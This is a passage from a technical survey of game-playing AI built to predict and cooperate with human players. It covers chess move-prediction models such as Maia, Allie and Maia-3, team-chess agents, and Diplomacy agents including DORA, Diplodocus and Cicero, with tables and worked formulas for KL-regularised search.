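| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Accuracy improved only slightly, by at most 1.1 points, but playing strength improved a lot. Some settings won over 90% of games against the clone alone while still predicting people's moves better than it did.

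Accuracy and strength can rise together because the clone makes some mistakes that its human models would not. If it likes a natural-looking move that loses a piece two moves later, a player rated 1900 will often notice and play something else. Correcting the clone's choice then makes it both stronger and more human. But a player rated 1100 often misses the same threat, and correcting the clone makes it a worse predictor of that player. The table fits this explanation. Search at c_puct = 2 is the best setting for players rated 1900, but is already worse than no search for those rated 1100. At 0.5, the search overrules the human model too often for every group. (This kind of search doesn't work in Diplomacy, where everyone moves at once, so Jacob and colleagues developed another algorithm, piKL-hedge, for that game.)

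### Later models of the average player

Maia's separate networks can make inconsistent predictions. They might predict that players rated 1300 will find a move, players rated 1400 will miss it and players rated 1500 will find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. The probability it assigned to the correct move rose steadily with rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the original. Changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and changing the opponent's altered it in up to 6%. Average accuracy over three skill groups was 53.25%, almost two percentage points above the best single Maia network.

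*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, which works like a language model, with moves in place of words. Allie learned from 91 million games and also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes Maia-3, which represents each of the 64 squares separately and uses the current position and the seven before it as input. The next table compares the models on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, which give each player a few minutes.

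| Model | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|
| Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| Allie | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, without search | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that nobody had built to play chess, scored 53.7% on this test, more than Maia or Maia-2.

Much of the improvement seems to come from the history of the game. People follow plans, and their last few moves reveal what they are trying to do. Monroe and colleagues found that accuracy rose substantially as they added earlier positions, up to seven. *Otter* (2026), a model that uses both the history and the clock, reached 55.23% accuracy, while a version given only the position reached 47.61%. In theory, a player needs only the current position, and Tang and colleagues left the earlier moves out of Maia-2 because they thought the effect on people was small.

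Allie also explores more lines in positions where it predicts that a person would think for longer, with an average of 50. Zhang and colleagues tested it in 7,483 Lichess games against 2,412 people, with Allie set to each opponent's rating. Without search, its strength differed from its opponents' by 127 rating points on average. Spreading the same amount of search evenly over all moves cut this to 80, and matching search to predicted human thinking time cut it to 49. Against opponents rated 2500, Allie played at 2136 without search and at 2528 with it. Its overall accuracy at predicting moves was only 0.2 percentage points higher with search. Accuracy is therefore a very poor measure of whether a model plays as well as the people it imitates, because most moves are fairly easy to predict and a few hard ones can decide a game.

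### Experts and individuals

Search also clearly improves accuracy for the strongest players. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) took the 16 moves to which Maia-3 gave the highest probabilities, evaluated them with Stockfish, and trained a small network to adjust the probabilities. For blitz players rated above 3000, accuracy rose from 60.1% to 66.1%. Between 2500 and 2800, the fit to human moves improved by less than 1%. The biggest gains came where Maia-3's most probable move had a tactical flaw and the player had avoided it. Search helped in Go too, but only in predicting professionals' moves. It helped as much for games from 2014–15 as for games from 2025, which suggests that the players were calculating rather than repeating moves learned from a computer.

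The data needed careful cleaning because at least three quarters of the raw decisions at ratings above 3000 came from computer accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. A model trained on the raw data at that level would have learned largely from machines.

Other work tries to predict the moves of a particular person. Carlson reports that retraining a whole Maia network on one player's games improved accuracy by 4 to 5 points but needed at least 5,000 games. *Learning to Imitate with Less* needs only about 20 games because it matches a new player to players the model was already trained on. Carlson's own method describes each player with 32 numbers. It begins to improve predictions after about two games, but the improvement in fit is small, about 0.4% for players rated above 2500 and 1.1% for club players.

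### Predicting mistakes

Prediction accuracy measures only how often a model's top-ranked move is the one the player made. A model that correctly gives a blunder a probability of 0.3 gets no credit when the player makes it if the model gave another move a higher probability. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the measure for ignoring this natural variation in what people do. The problem is worst for mistakes, which take many forms and are seldom the most likely move. Both Maia and Maia-2 become less accurate as the quality of the human move falls, although Maia-2 gives a higher probability than Maia to the blunders people made.

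A model can also predict whether a player is about to blunder without predicting the move itself. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg defined a blunder as a move that lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, and trained a separate network on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. It was right 67.7% of the time from the position alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the ratings, the clocks and an engine's score for the position. It did far better than Maia at this task. Groups were easier to predict than individuals. For positions that had occurred more than ten times, another network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of the players would blunder.

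These tests used equal numbers of positions with and without a blunder, so guessing would score 50%. Blunders are much rarer in real games. If one move in twenty were a blunder, and the network were right 71.7% of the time on both kinds of move, only about one warning in eight would be correct.

Time pressure is a major cause of blunders, but the standard tests leave out moves made with under 30 seconds left. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) kept these moves and gave their model the clock times, the time limits and the pace of recent moves. It was only 0.7 points more accurate overall than an almost identical model without this information, but 2.5 points more accurate when a player had less than 5% of the starting time left.

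In those positions, people blundered on 11.6% of moves, the model with the clock on 11.4% and the model without it on 9.5%. The model with the clock blundered on only 9.0% when it was given the same positions with false clock data showing plenty of time. A model without the clock learns an average of calm and hurried play, so it plays too weakly when there is plenty of time and too well when there is little. This resembles the *Overcooked* clone that mixed clockwise and anticlockwise walkers. Predicting how often people blunder is easier than predicting their next blunder, but an agent can already use the rate to decide when a partner needs a safe position.

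A larger version of the model beat Maia-3 by 0.4 points under Maia-3's usual test conditions, and by almost five points when players were in severe time trouble. Scrambling the clock data removed most of the lead in time trouble.

A model can also predict a novice's mistakes while having knowledge that the novice lacks. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, collected over a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting but finds the best move at a high one. Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, from the network's internal state with about 96% accuracy, whatever the rating setting. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest settings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The network had information about the threats at every setting, but the setting changed how it used that information.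 A teacher who used Maia-2 to predict a pupil's mistakes therefore couldn't use the network's internal state to infer what the pupil knows.

### Sharing a side with a weaker partner

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) turned chess into a cooperative game in two ways in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*. In their tag-team format, a strong and a weak player share each side. A coin toss before every move decides which player makes it, and they cannot consult each other. The strong player therefore has to leave positions that the weak one can handle. The other format, hand and brain, is already popular with people. The strong player, the brain, names a type of piece, and the weak player, the hand, chooses a move with it. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that, as the brain, he often picks moves that are not the best but suit his partner.

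The weak player on both sides was Maia 1100. The opposing strong player was a version of Leela rated about 3050, and the researchers built three alternatives to it:

- The tree agent is Maia with Monte Carlo tree search. It uses no superhuman engine and judges positions by what Maia would do in them.
- The expector uses models of the other players to simulate what may happen next. In the tag-team format, it considers all four possible results of the next two coin tosses and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. As the brain, it averages over the moves its partner might make with each type of piece.
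- The attuned agent is Leela with further training on 10,000 games in the same format.

The table shows the share of points each agent won against Leela, with a draw counting as half a point. The figures for ordinary chess are for the tag-team versions.

| Strong player | Ordinary chess, alone | Tag team | Hand and brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree agent | 0.5% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Expector | 14.0% | 66.5% | 56.5% |
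| Attuned agent | 12.5% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| Maia 1100 | 0.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |

All three beat Leela in both formats, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. Maia lost badly in the strong player's role, so being weaker than Leela was not enough to win. The contrast was sharpest for the tree agent, which hardly ever took a point from Leela when playing alone but won 60% of the points as the brain.

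Part of this gain came from exploiting the weak player on the other side rather than from cooperation. Hamade and colleagues separated the two effects in the tag-team format. An expector that only set traps for the opposing Maia won 62.5%, and one that only tried to help its partner won 57.0%. The second figure is the better guide to how much a partner model helps in a task with no opponents. When the tree agent played as the brain, it made its partner's moves slightly worse on average, but gained by causing more errors on the other side.

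The agents also had an unusually good human model, since they played with the same Maia they were designed for. Carroll and colleagues had avoided this in *Overcooked* by using separate clones for training and testing. When Hamade and colleagues changed the weak players, the results became less reliable. Agents designed for Maia 1900 still won with Maia 1100, scoring 51% to 57%. But when agents designed for Maia 1100 played with Maia 1900, three of the six combinations lost, with scores as low as 37.5%. The researchers suspect that agents designed for weaker players take risks to set traps, which backfire when a better player doesn't fall for them.

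Matching the partner's strength wasn't enough either. When the partner was a weakened Stockfish that played about as well as Maia 1100 but in a very different style, the expector and the attuned agent both scored 44%, worse than Leela with no partner model at all. The expector did better with 23 networks that imitated individual Lichess players. It used the standard Maia nearest to each player's rating as its model, and its median score was 53.3%, with significant wins with 18 of the networks. These partners were themselves adapted versions of Maia, though, and no people played in any of the experiments.

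## Diplomacy without talk: search and self-play held close to human play

The rules of Hamade and colleagues' team chess fixed the teams, but the seven players in *Diplomacy*, a board game about the European powers of the early twentieth century, choose their own allies and can switch on any turn. Cooperation is almost essential, yet only one player can win. People usually negotiate between turns, but the "no-press" version bans all talk, so players can propose an alliance only through their moves. To gain allies, an agent has to interpret other players' moves correctly and make moves that people will understand.

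### Orders that have to match

The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain a supply centre. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of armies and fleets, and wins outright by holding 18 centres. Each turn, all players write an order for each of their units and reveal the orders at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, help carry an army across water, or support another unit.

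The support order matters most for cooperation. One unit alone can't dislodge another, so an attack on a defended province needs support, which can come from another player's unit. But the support counts only if it matches the order the other player wrote. Two neighbours who both want to attack a third therefore have to choose the same target and attacker without discussing it.

Many games between experienced players end in a draw, which researchers usually score by sum of squares. If player i holds Cᵢ centres at the end,

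score = Cᵢ² / Σ Cⱼ²

where the sum runs over all the players. If four players survive with 12, 10, 8 and 4 centres, they score 44%, 31%, 20% and 5%. Seven equally good players average one seventh each, or 14.3%.

The scores always add up to 100%, so the game is zero-sum. But self-play does not have the guarantee it has in chess, because with seven players, two can gain together at the expense of the other five.

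### DORA, an agent trained from scratch

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without any human data. One of its two neural networks estimates each player's final score from a position, and the other proposes plausible sets of orders. On each turn of a self-play game, the program takes a short list of proposed order sets for every player, estimates the value of the positions they would lead to, and computes an approximate equilibrium of this one-turn game. The players follow the equilibrium, and the program then trains both networks on it.

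The short list can miss important order sets, since a unit has 26 legal orders on average and a player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations. In one position, France is doing well, but exactly two sets of Austrian orders would dislodge a key unit. Random sampling would find one of them about once in a million tries. DORA therefore takes good order sets already on the list, varies the orders of a few neighbouring units, and adds a new set if it does better than the current equilibrium.

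In a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, DORA was superhuman. Top players could practise against it as much as they liked, but it won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% over 13 games as France, which is considered the harder side.

The seven-player results were very different. Bakhtin and colleagues tested one agent against six copies of another. SearchBot, an older program, adds a one-turn search to a behavioural clone. The human-initialised agent uses nearly the same training method as DORA, but it starts from networks trained on human games and always takes its candidate orders during training from the human model.

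| One copy of | Six copies of | Score of the single agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| Human-initialised agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-initialised agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

In the last two rows, two runs of the same training method each did badly among copies of the other. The runs should be about equally strong, so weak play can't explain these results. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that the runs had probably reached different equilibria, as happened in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game. An agent used to attacking one target will write useless support orders among players used to attacking another.

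Starting from human play helped the agent against human-like opponents but did not keep it human-like. Jacob and colleagues later found that DORA's accuracy in predicting human play was 29.1% and the human-initialised agent's was 37.8%, both poor compared with a clone's.

### Hedge: searching when everyone moves at once

Since the tree search used in chess can't handle simultaneous orders, Diplomacy agents use methods that find an equilibrium for the current turn. One of these, hedge, simulates the turn over and over. After each round it works out, for every action a on a player's list, the average reward Q(a) that the action would have earned against what the other players did in the rounds so far. In the next round, the player chooses with probabilities

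π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/κ)

where κ is a temperature that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t after t rounds. Early on, κ is large and the choice is close to random. Later, the player increasingly favours whatever has worked best.

A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing the best fixed policy against the same opponents. Under hedge, average regret per round goes to zero. When everyone uses hedge, average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a distribution over everyone's joint actions from which no player would gain by committing in advance to a policy of its own. This is a weaker condition than the equilibrium defined at the start, in which players choose independently, because it allows their choices to be correlated, as if they had all seen the same signal. In two-player zero-sum games, the average policies also converge to that stronger equilibrium, and in practice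 they often come close to it in other games too.

The update does not favour human conventions. SearchBot took its candidate orders and its estimates of each position's value from models trained on human games, but its equilibrium search still made it much worse than a clone at predicting people's orders.

### piKL-hedge: adding the anchor policy

Jacob and colleagues changed what each player in the search tries to maximise. In their algorithm, piKL-hedge, player i has the utility

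uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λᵢ · KL(πᵢ‖τᵢ)

where uᵢ is the player's expected reward, π₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's policies and τᵢ is the anchor policy, a clone of human players. This is the penalised objective from the introduction, except that every player now has one and the rewards depend on what all the others do. The update becomes

π(a) ∝ exp{(Q(a) + λ log τ(a)) / (κ + λ)}

If λ is zero, this is ordinary hedge, and if λ is very large, the player follows the anchor. As κ shrinks to zero over the rounds, the formula approaches τ(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ), the best policy for a single decision.

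As an example, take two allies who can attack province A or province B. One of them attacks and the other supports. Each gets 1 if they choose the same province and 0 if they don't. In the human records, players in either role choose A 80% of the time. Suppose that in the first 100 rounds of the search, the supporter has happened to choose A 40 times and B 60 times. For the attacker, then, Q(A) = 0.4 and Q(B) = 0.6, and κ is 1/√100, or 0.1. With λ = 0.5, the exponents are

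A: (0.4 + 0.5 × log 0.8) / 0.6 = (0.4 − 0.112) / 0.6 = 0.48

B: (0.6 + 0.5 × log 0.2) / 0.6 = (0.6 − 0.805) / 0.6 = −0.34

Taking exponentials gives 1.62 and 0.71, so the attacker chooses A in the next round with probability 1.62/2.33, or 69%. With λ = 0.1 the probability is 42%, and with ordinary hedge it is 12%. Without the anchor, a chance run of Bs in the simulation is enough to push both allies toward a convention that people rarely use.

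The same example shows how large λ has to be. Once the search has settled, each ally chooses A with a probability p that satisfies

p/(1 − p) = 4 · exp((2p − 1)/λ)

With λ = 0.5, this has only one solution, in which both allies choose A, the human convention, 96% of the time. With λ = 0.1, there is also a solution in which both almost always choose B. This second solution exists only when λ is below about 0.225, where the penalty is too small to rule it out. The threshold is proportional to what the allies gain by matching orders. If matching raised each ally's final score by only 0.02, a λ of 0.0045 would be enough to rule out the second solution.

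Jacob and colleagues tested piKL-hedge with networks trained only on human games. At λ = 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as accurately as the clone did, and scored 1.4 times as much as the clone in games against six copies of it. At λ = 0.001, it beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. A mild penalty therefore made the agent both stronger and more human-like, presumably because it better predicted the human-like players around it. piKL-hedge did not clearly predict people better than the clone at any setting, whereas the tree search in chess and Go did.

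### A population of player types

With a single λ, the search holds every player equally close to the clone. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues replaced the single value with a probability distribution in an algorithm called DiL-piKL ("DiL" stands for "distributional lambda"). In each round of the search, every player draws a λ at random from the distribution and uses it to update its policy. The distribution can be read as a population of player types. Types with a high λ play much like the clone, while those with a low λ look harder for the best move. Players don't know each other's types, so each responds to the whole mixture.

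The agent uses a spread of λ values to predict the other players, because real players vary from habitual to calculating, but it plays as a low-λ type itself. A high λ would mainly make it copy people's mistakes, and a good partner needs to play close to a best response to how people play. The other players don't know the agent's type either, so the search first computes their policies as if the agent could be any member of the population. The agent then chooses its own orders with the low λ.

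Several simpler agents are extreme cases of this scheme. If every player's λ is zero, the result is an equilibrium search that takes no account of how people play, as in DORA. If the agent's λ is zero and the others' is infinite, the agent plays a best response to a clone, like the agents in *Overcooked*. If the agent's λ is infinite too, it plays exactly as the clone does.

In most of the experiments, the λ values for the population were 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, all equally likely, and the agent played with 0.0001. This penalty is so weak that if people choose one set of orders a hundred times as often as another, the agent will choose both equally often when the rarer set's expected score is higher by only 0.0001 × log 100, or about 0.05 percentage points. The agent's compatibility with people therefore comes mostly from its predictions of them and from the list of orders it considers.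 On the first turn, Bakhtin and colleagues used higher values and had the agent play with 0.01, which made its openings more varied and more like people's.

### What the theorems cover

Jacob and colleagues prove that, in a game with any number of players, the average policy from piKL-hedge eventually has a KL divergence from the anchor of at most D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the player's reward. This bound is loose. A Diplomacy score is at most 1, so the bound is 10 at λ = 0.1, but an agent that always made a move people make once in a thousand times would have a divergence of only log 1000, or about 6.9. For two-player zero-sum games, they also prove that the average policies are close to an equilibrium of the original game, without the penalty, with an error of at most λ log(1/τ), where τ is the anchor's probability for its least likely action.

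Bakhtin and colleagues prove a bound on DiL-piKL's regret, with the penalty included. The bound holds for every player and every type, in games with any number of players and whatever the others do. Total regret grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, so the average per round soon becomes very small. Their convergence theorem is stronger but covers only two-player zero-sum games. In these games, the players' current policies, as well as their averages over all rounds, converge to the unique equilibrium of the penalised game.

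For seven-player Diplomacy, the only guarantee is the regret bound. If every player has low regret, joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium of the penalised game. There may be several such equilibria, as there are for the two allies when λ is small, and no theorem guarantees that the search will find the one people use.

### Putting the search inside self-play

How well a one-turn search works depends on how accurately it values the positions at the end of the turn. Values learned from human games reflect how the recorded players went on to play, which may differ from what would happen with a stronger agent in the game. DORA's values are based on the assumption that everyone will go on playing like DORA.

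RL-DiL-piKL keeps DORA's training loop but computes each turn's policies with DiL-piKL. Bakhtin and colleagues first trained a clone on about 46,000 games from the website webDiplomacy, using only moves by the top half of rated players. The clone serves as the fixed anchor policy and provides the starting weights for the network that proposes orders. The value network starts from estimates learned on the same games. During self-play, each player's λ is drawn at random from the population, so the games include both habitual and calculating play. The value network learns how much positions are worth when such players continue the game, and the proposal network learns to suggest orders typical of every type of player. DORA's method for discovering unusual orders was unnecessary.

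Bakhtin and colleagues called the resulting agent Diplodocus and trained two versions. Diplodocus-High used λ values of 0.01 and 0.1 in training, and Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1. Most of the improvement came from self-play training. When the researchers used DiL-piKL only at playing time, with networks trained purely on human games, it did little or no better than ordinary hedge. It did much better with the networks from self-play.

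They also followed several agents through training, checking their predictions on about 630 human games that the clone had not seen. DORA and another agent trained without a penalty moved further from human play as training went on, even though the second had started from the clone. Diplodocus-High, which was trained with the penalty, became much stronger while its accuracy stayed high. So in Diplomacy, keeping an agent close to human play requires a penalty throughout training, even if the agent starts from the clone.

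### Scores among programs and among people

Bakhtin and colleagues compared Diplodocus with other agents in games with a mixed population of programs, then entered four of the agents in a tournament with people. BRBot is an approximate best response to the clone. It is trained like Diplodocus, except that its own λ is zero and the other players follow the clone.

| Agent | Average score among programs | Average score among people | Tournament rank out of 43 |
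|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 28% ± 1 | 27% ± 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 29% ± 1 | 26% ± 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 18% ± 1 | 23% ± 4 | 6 |
| DORA | 13% ± 1 | 13% ± 3 | 32 |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors. The ranking covers everyone who played at least five games. Its ratings adjust for how strong each player's opponents were and which country the player was given, since France, for example, is easier to play than England.

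The tournament consisted of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had six people and one agent, and each agent played 50 games. The players knew there was an agent at the table but not which player it was, so they could not gang up on it. They were paid by the hour rather than by results, to discourage collusion. The contractor running the games ended many of the first 80 or so games earlier than the rules specified.

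Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games. (One person averaged 35% over two games, and another scored 29% in a single game.) Both versions clearly beat the 14.3% that an average player would get, and Diplodocus-High's lead over DORA is almost three standard errors. Its 4-point lead over BRBot has a standard error of about 5.7, so it could easily be chance. Each agent would have needed about 400 games instead of 50 for a 4-point gap to reach two standard errors. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that the tournament does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot, or show that Diplodocus is better than the best humans.

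The games among programs do separate them, with a gap of at least 10 points and a standard error of about 1.4. But the population may have favoured Diplodocus, because five of the eight standard members also used DiL-piKL. Diplodocus was mostly playing with programs that behaved much as its training had assumed. It is hard to tell how much this helped, but BRBot's deficit was smaller among people, who do not use the algorithm.

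### What three experts thought of the agents

Three expert players also judged the agents without knowing which was which. Each expert reviewed seven of each agent's tournament games, one for each country, and no two experts saw the same games.

All three experts named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with, but they disagreed about which version. The first and third thought Diplodocus-Low was the strongest. The second chose Diplodocus-High and called Diplodocus-Low "very weak", saying it tended to abandon its own position for doubtful adventures. The first expert ranked BRBot slightly above Diplodocus-High and would least like to cooperate with Diplodocus-High, because it seemed to be playing only for itself. There were seven games per agent, so part of the disagreement may reflect which games each expert saw.

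The comments on the weaker agents are more consistent. DORA started conflicts with too many neighbours at once and then failed to get help. According to the first expert, it did try to cooperate but misjudged what people would do. In one game as Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack, and the expert thought it made no allowance for players who want revenge. DORA had only ever played with copies of itself, so it had had little opportunity to learn about revenge.

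The first expert described BRBot, by contrast, as "hyperactively trying to coordinate", signalling friendship to every other player, which amounts to signalling nothing. The third expert noticed that it sometimes supported other players' moves in ways that invited them to take its own supply centres.

### Do clones blunder more than people?

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons why a best response to a clone falls short. The clone makes very bad moves more often than people do, so an agent trained with it learns to rely on blunders that people seldom make. The agent also adapts too closely to the quirks of that clone.

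The first reason matters most in positions where one mistake is fatal. Diplomacy players often set up a stalemate line, a defensive formation that a stronger attacker can't break as long as the defender's orders are right every turn. Suppose the defender has to hold out for ten turns. If people get the orders right on 99.5% of turns, the line holds in 95% of games. If the clone gets them right on 95% of turns, the line holds in only 60%. This small difference per turn would lead an agent trained with the clone to overvalue attacking such a line and undervalue having one.

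DiL-piKL makes large mistakes rarer in its model of people without eliminating small ones. If the clone gives a bad move a probability of 2% and all the alternatives are equally good, the move's average probability across the four λ values used in the tournament depends on how much worse it is than the alternatives.

| Cost of the move in expected score | Probability under the clone | Average probability under DiL-piKL |
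|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.2% |

The assumption here is that people avoid worse mistakes more reliably. Bakhtin and colleagues didn't measure how often people and clones make very bad moves in Diplomacy, so their evidence is indirect. Clones play worse than the people they imitate, and Diplodocus, whose model of people makes fewer blunders, scored higher than BRBot, though not by a clear margin in games with people. The second expert's remark that BRBot did best when its neighbours made severe mistakes also fits the explanation.

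Results from chess suggest that clones do not always blunder more often than people. In severe time trouble, the model that Dziwniel and Lu trained with clock data blundered about as often as people did. But a Diplomacy clone might be expected to do worse, because it had 46,000 games to learn from rather than many millions, and it has to choose an order for every unit. If each order had a 1% chance of being senseless, a player with ten units would make at least one senseless order on almost 10% of turns.

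Overfitting could also account for much of the result, and it better explains the behaviour that two of the experts found odd. A person would have little reason to trust a neighbour who offers support to everyone. But if the clone responded well to such offers, BRBot would have learned to keep making them, which is the problem that Hu and colleagues describe. DiL-piKL both reduces the number of blunders and varies the partners, so we can't tell from the comparison with BRBot which change helped more. It would be fairly simple to test the blunder claim directly. Researchers could estimate how much each order set in the held-out human games hurt the player's prospects, do the same for order sets sampled from the clone in the same positions, and compare how often disastrous ones occur in the two groups.

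### Extensions since 2022

Theorists have since studied games with the same kind of penalty in which the learner has only a fixed set of recorded plays and can't try new ones. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, prove that in two-player zero-sum games the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of recorded plays, compared with 1/√n for earlier methods. A hundred times as much data therefore lowers the bound on the error by a factor of about 100 rather than 10. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) covers two-player games that last for many moves.

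Two other papers go beyond two players. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) obtains the 1/n rate for games with any number of players and any mix of shared and conflicting interests, and gives a practical way to compute coarse correlated equilibria in them. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) applies the penalty to games in which a single function approximately tracks what each player gains by changing its policy. These settings are closer to Diplomacy than those of the 2022 theorems. But all four papers take the anchor policy as given and study how to learn the penalised game well, so their guarantees would hold even if the anchor were a poor model of people.

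*DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) replaces the specialised networks with a language model. Xu and colleagues collected games played by DipNet, an early model trained to imitate human players, and ran piKL-hedge on the positions with DipNet as the anchor. They then trained the language model to reproduce the resulting policy one unit at a time, giving it the orders already chosen for other units as input. This turns one choice among up to 10⁶⁴ combinations into a series of choices among about 26 orders each. They prove that, in theory, the unit-by-unit policies combine into exactly the policy piKL-hedge would give for the whole set of orders.

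In games among programs, with no search during play, DipLLM scored 23.0%, Cicero, built for the version with talk, scored 20.8%, and DORA scored 5.7%. Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed only about 1.5% as much training data as Cicero. However, they didn't test it with people, and DORA's results in 2021 had already shown how much a score in this game depends on the other players.

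## Diplomacy with talk: human-like moves and messages in Cicero

In the full game of *Diplomacy*, players exchange private messages before each turn and then write their orders in secret. They reveal plans, propose joint attacks and promise to keep their units away from a border, but none of this is binding. An agent must therefore predict orders from both the conversation and the board, without assuming that every message is truthful. It must also write messages that people will understand and act on.

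Meta's Cicero was the first agent to play Diplomacy with messages between players at a human level. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues describe it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022). Their data came from 125,261 games on webDiplomacy. About a third of these games included messages, almost 13 million in total.

### A clone that believes what it reads

Cicero starts from a behavioural clone that predicts every player's orders from the board, the recent orders and the messages that one player has seen. A false message can easily distort these predictions, as Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) show in their supplementary materials. In one position, the clone gives a 94% probability that England will send an army to Norway. Russia, which would much prefer the army to go to Belgium, then thanks England for agreeing to send it there. England has agreed to nothing, but the clone now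 gives Belgium an 85% probability. In the recorded games, people seldom sent such thanks without an agreement, so the clone learned that the thanks and the move go together, but not that the agreement causes both.

Planning corrects much of this. Cicero uses the clone as the anchor policy in DiL-piKL, the search from the previous section, which models players as seeking a high score while staying fairly close to the anchor. A message changes the anchor and therefore the prediction, but the search then lowers the probability of orders that would hurt the player giving them. Cicero relies less on a promise when the other player would gain more by breaking it, without trying to judge whether the message is a lie.

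Suppose an ally has promised not to attack and the clone gives a 90% probability to the ally keeping the promise. Cicero's search averages over six values of λ, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 0.3. If breaking the promise would raise the ally's expected score by half a percentage point, the probability of keeping it falls to about 70%. If the gain is five points, it falls to about 40%. (This leaves out an adjustment that Cicero makes for how uncertain the position is.)

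### From predictions to orders

Because conversations are private, Cicero runs a separate search for each of the other six players, based on the messages it has exchanged with that player. A neighbour whom Cicero and an ally plan to attack is then modelled as someone who has not heard about the attack. Cicero combines the six predictions, giving more weight to combinations of orders that players who talk to one another tend to produce. It then picks the set of orders a with the highest value of

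u(a) + λ log τ(a), with λ = 0.003

where u(a) is Cicero's expected score and τ(a) is the probability of those orders under the clone. This is the penalised objective from the introduction, restricted to policies that always take one action, since the KL divergence of such a policy from the anchor is −log τ(a). Cicero will choose orders that the clone considers a hundred times less likely than another set if they raise its expected score by at least 1.4 percentage points. For Diplodocus, in the version without talk, 0.05 points was enough. Cicero thus stays closer to what people would do after the same conversation.

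The expected scores come from self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Simulating conversations during self-play would have required too much computation, so the researchers based the penalty on an anchor policy that covers the orders of all seven players jointly. This policy preserves the patterns that talk produces, such as one player's support order matching another's attack. Against six agents that coordinated their orders, an agent using the resulting estimates scored 55%, compared with 47% for one using Diplodocus's training method. Among agents that acted independently, it scored lower, at 22% compared with 26%.

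### From orders to messages

Cicero's plan also guides its messages. Each message starts from an intent, which consists of orders for Cicero and for the recipient. Cicero's own orders are the ones it currently plans to play. For the recipient, it considers only orders that are reasonably likely according to both the search and a model of what people propose in conversation, and picks the ones that help Cicero most. It therefore asks for favours that people might grant. A language model then turns the intent into a message.

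The recorded games contain messages but no intents, so the researchers trained another model to label each message with the orders it implied. They left out the 5% of turns on which players seemed most likely to have lied, which they identified by calculating how probable a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the following turn. Experts later judged 93% of Cicero's unfiltered messages consistent with its plan, compared with 76% for a language model that was given neither the intent nor the board.

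Several filters then check each draft message. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and together they rejected 53% of drafts in games with people. Another filter removes messages that make Cicero's planned orders seem less likely. A third estimates how each of eight drafts would change the recipient's orders, and drops the three worst for Cicero when the differences are large. This last check helps stop Cicero from telling a neighbour where it is about to attack.

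Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. In an example from Bakhtin and colleagues, Cicero, playing France, has just asked England to stop their fight so that England can deal with Russia and France can deal with Italy.

| England's reply | Cicero's response |
|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet withdraws | Predicts with 85% probability that England will leave, withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast |
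| Refuses, saying it can't trust France | Predicts with about 90% probability that England will attack, attacks Edinburgh and keeps its armies on the coast |
| Agrees to leave if France's armies also abandon Kiel and Holland | Withdraws its fleet but keeps its armies where they are |

The last reply sounds friendly, but moving the armies would leave Cicero too exposed, so the search rejects that part of the deal.

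### The online league

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in a webDiplomacy league with five-minute negotiation periods. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its average score was 25.8%. Scores in a game sum to 100%, so the other six players' average of 12.4% follows from Cicero's and adds little. Cicero's rank among regular players is more informative. It came second of the 19 participants who played at least five games, behind a person who averaged 35% over 11 games.

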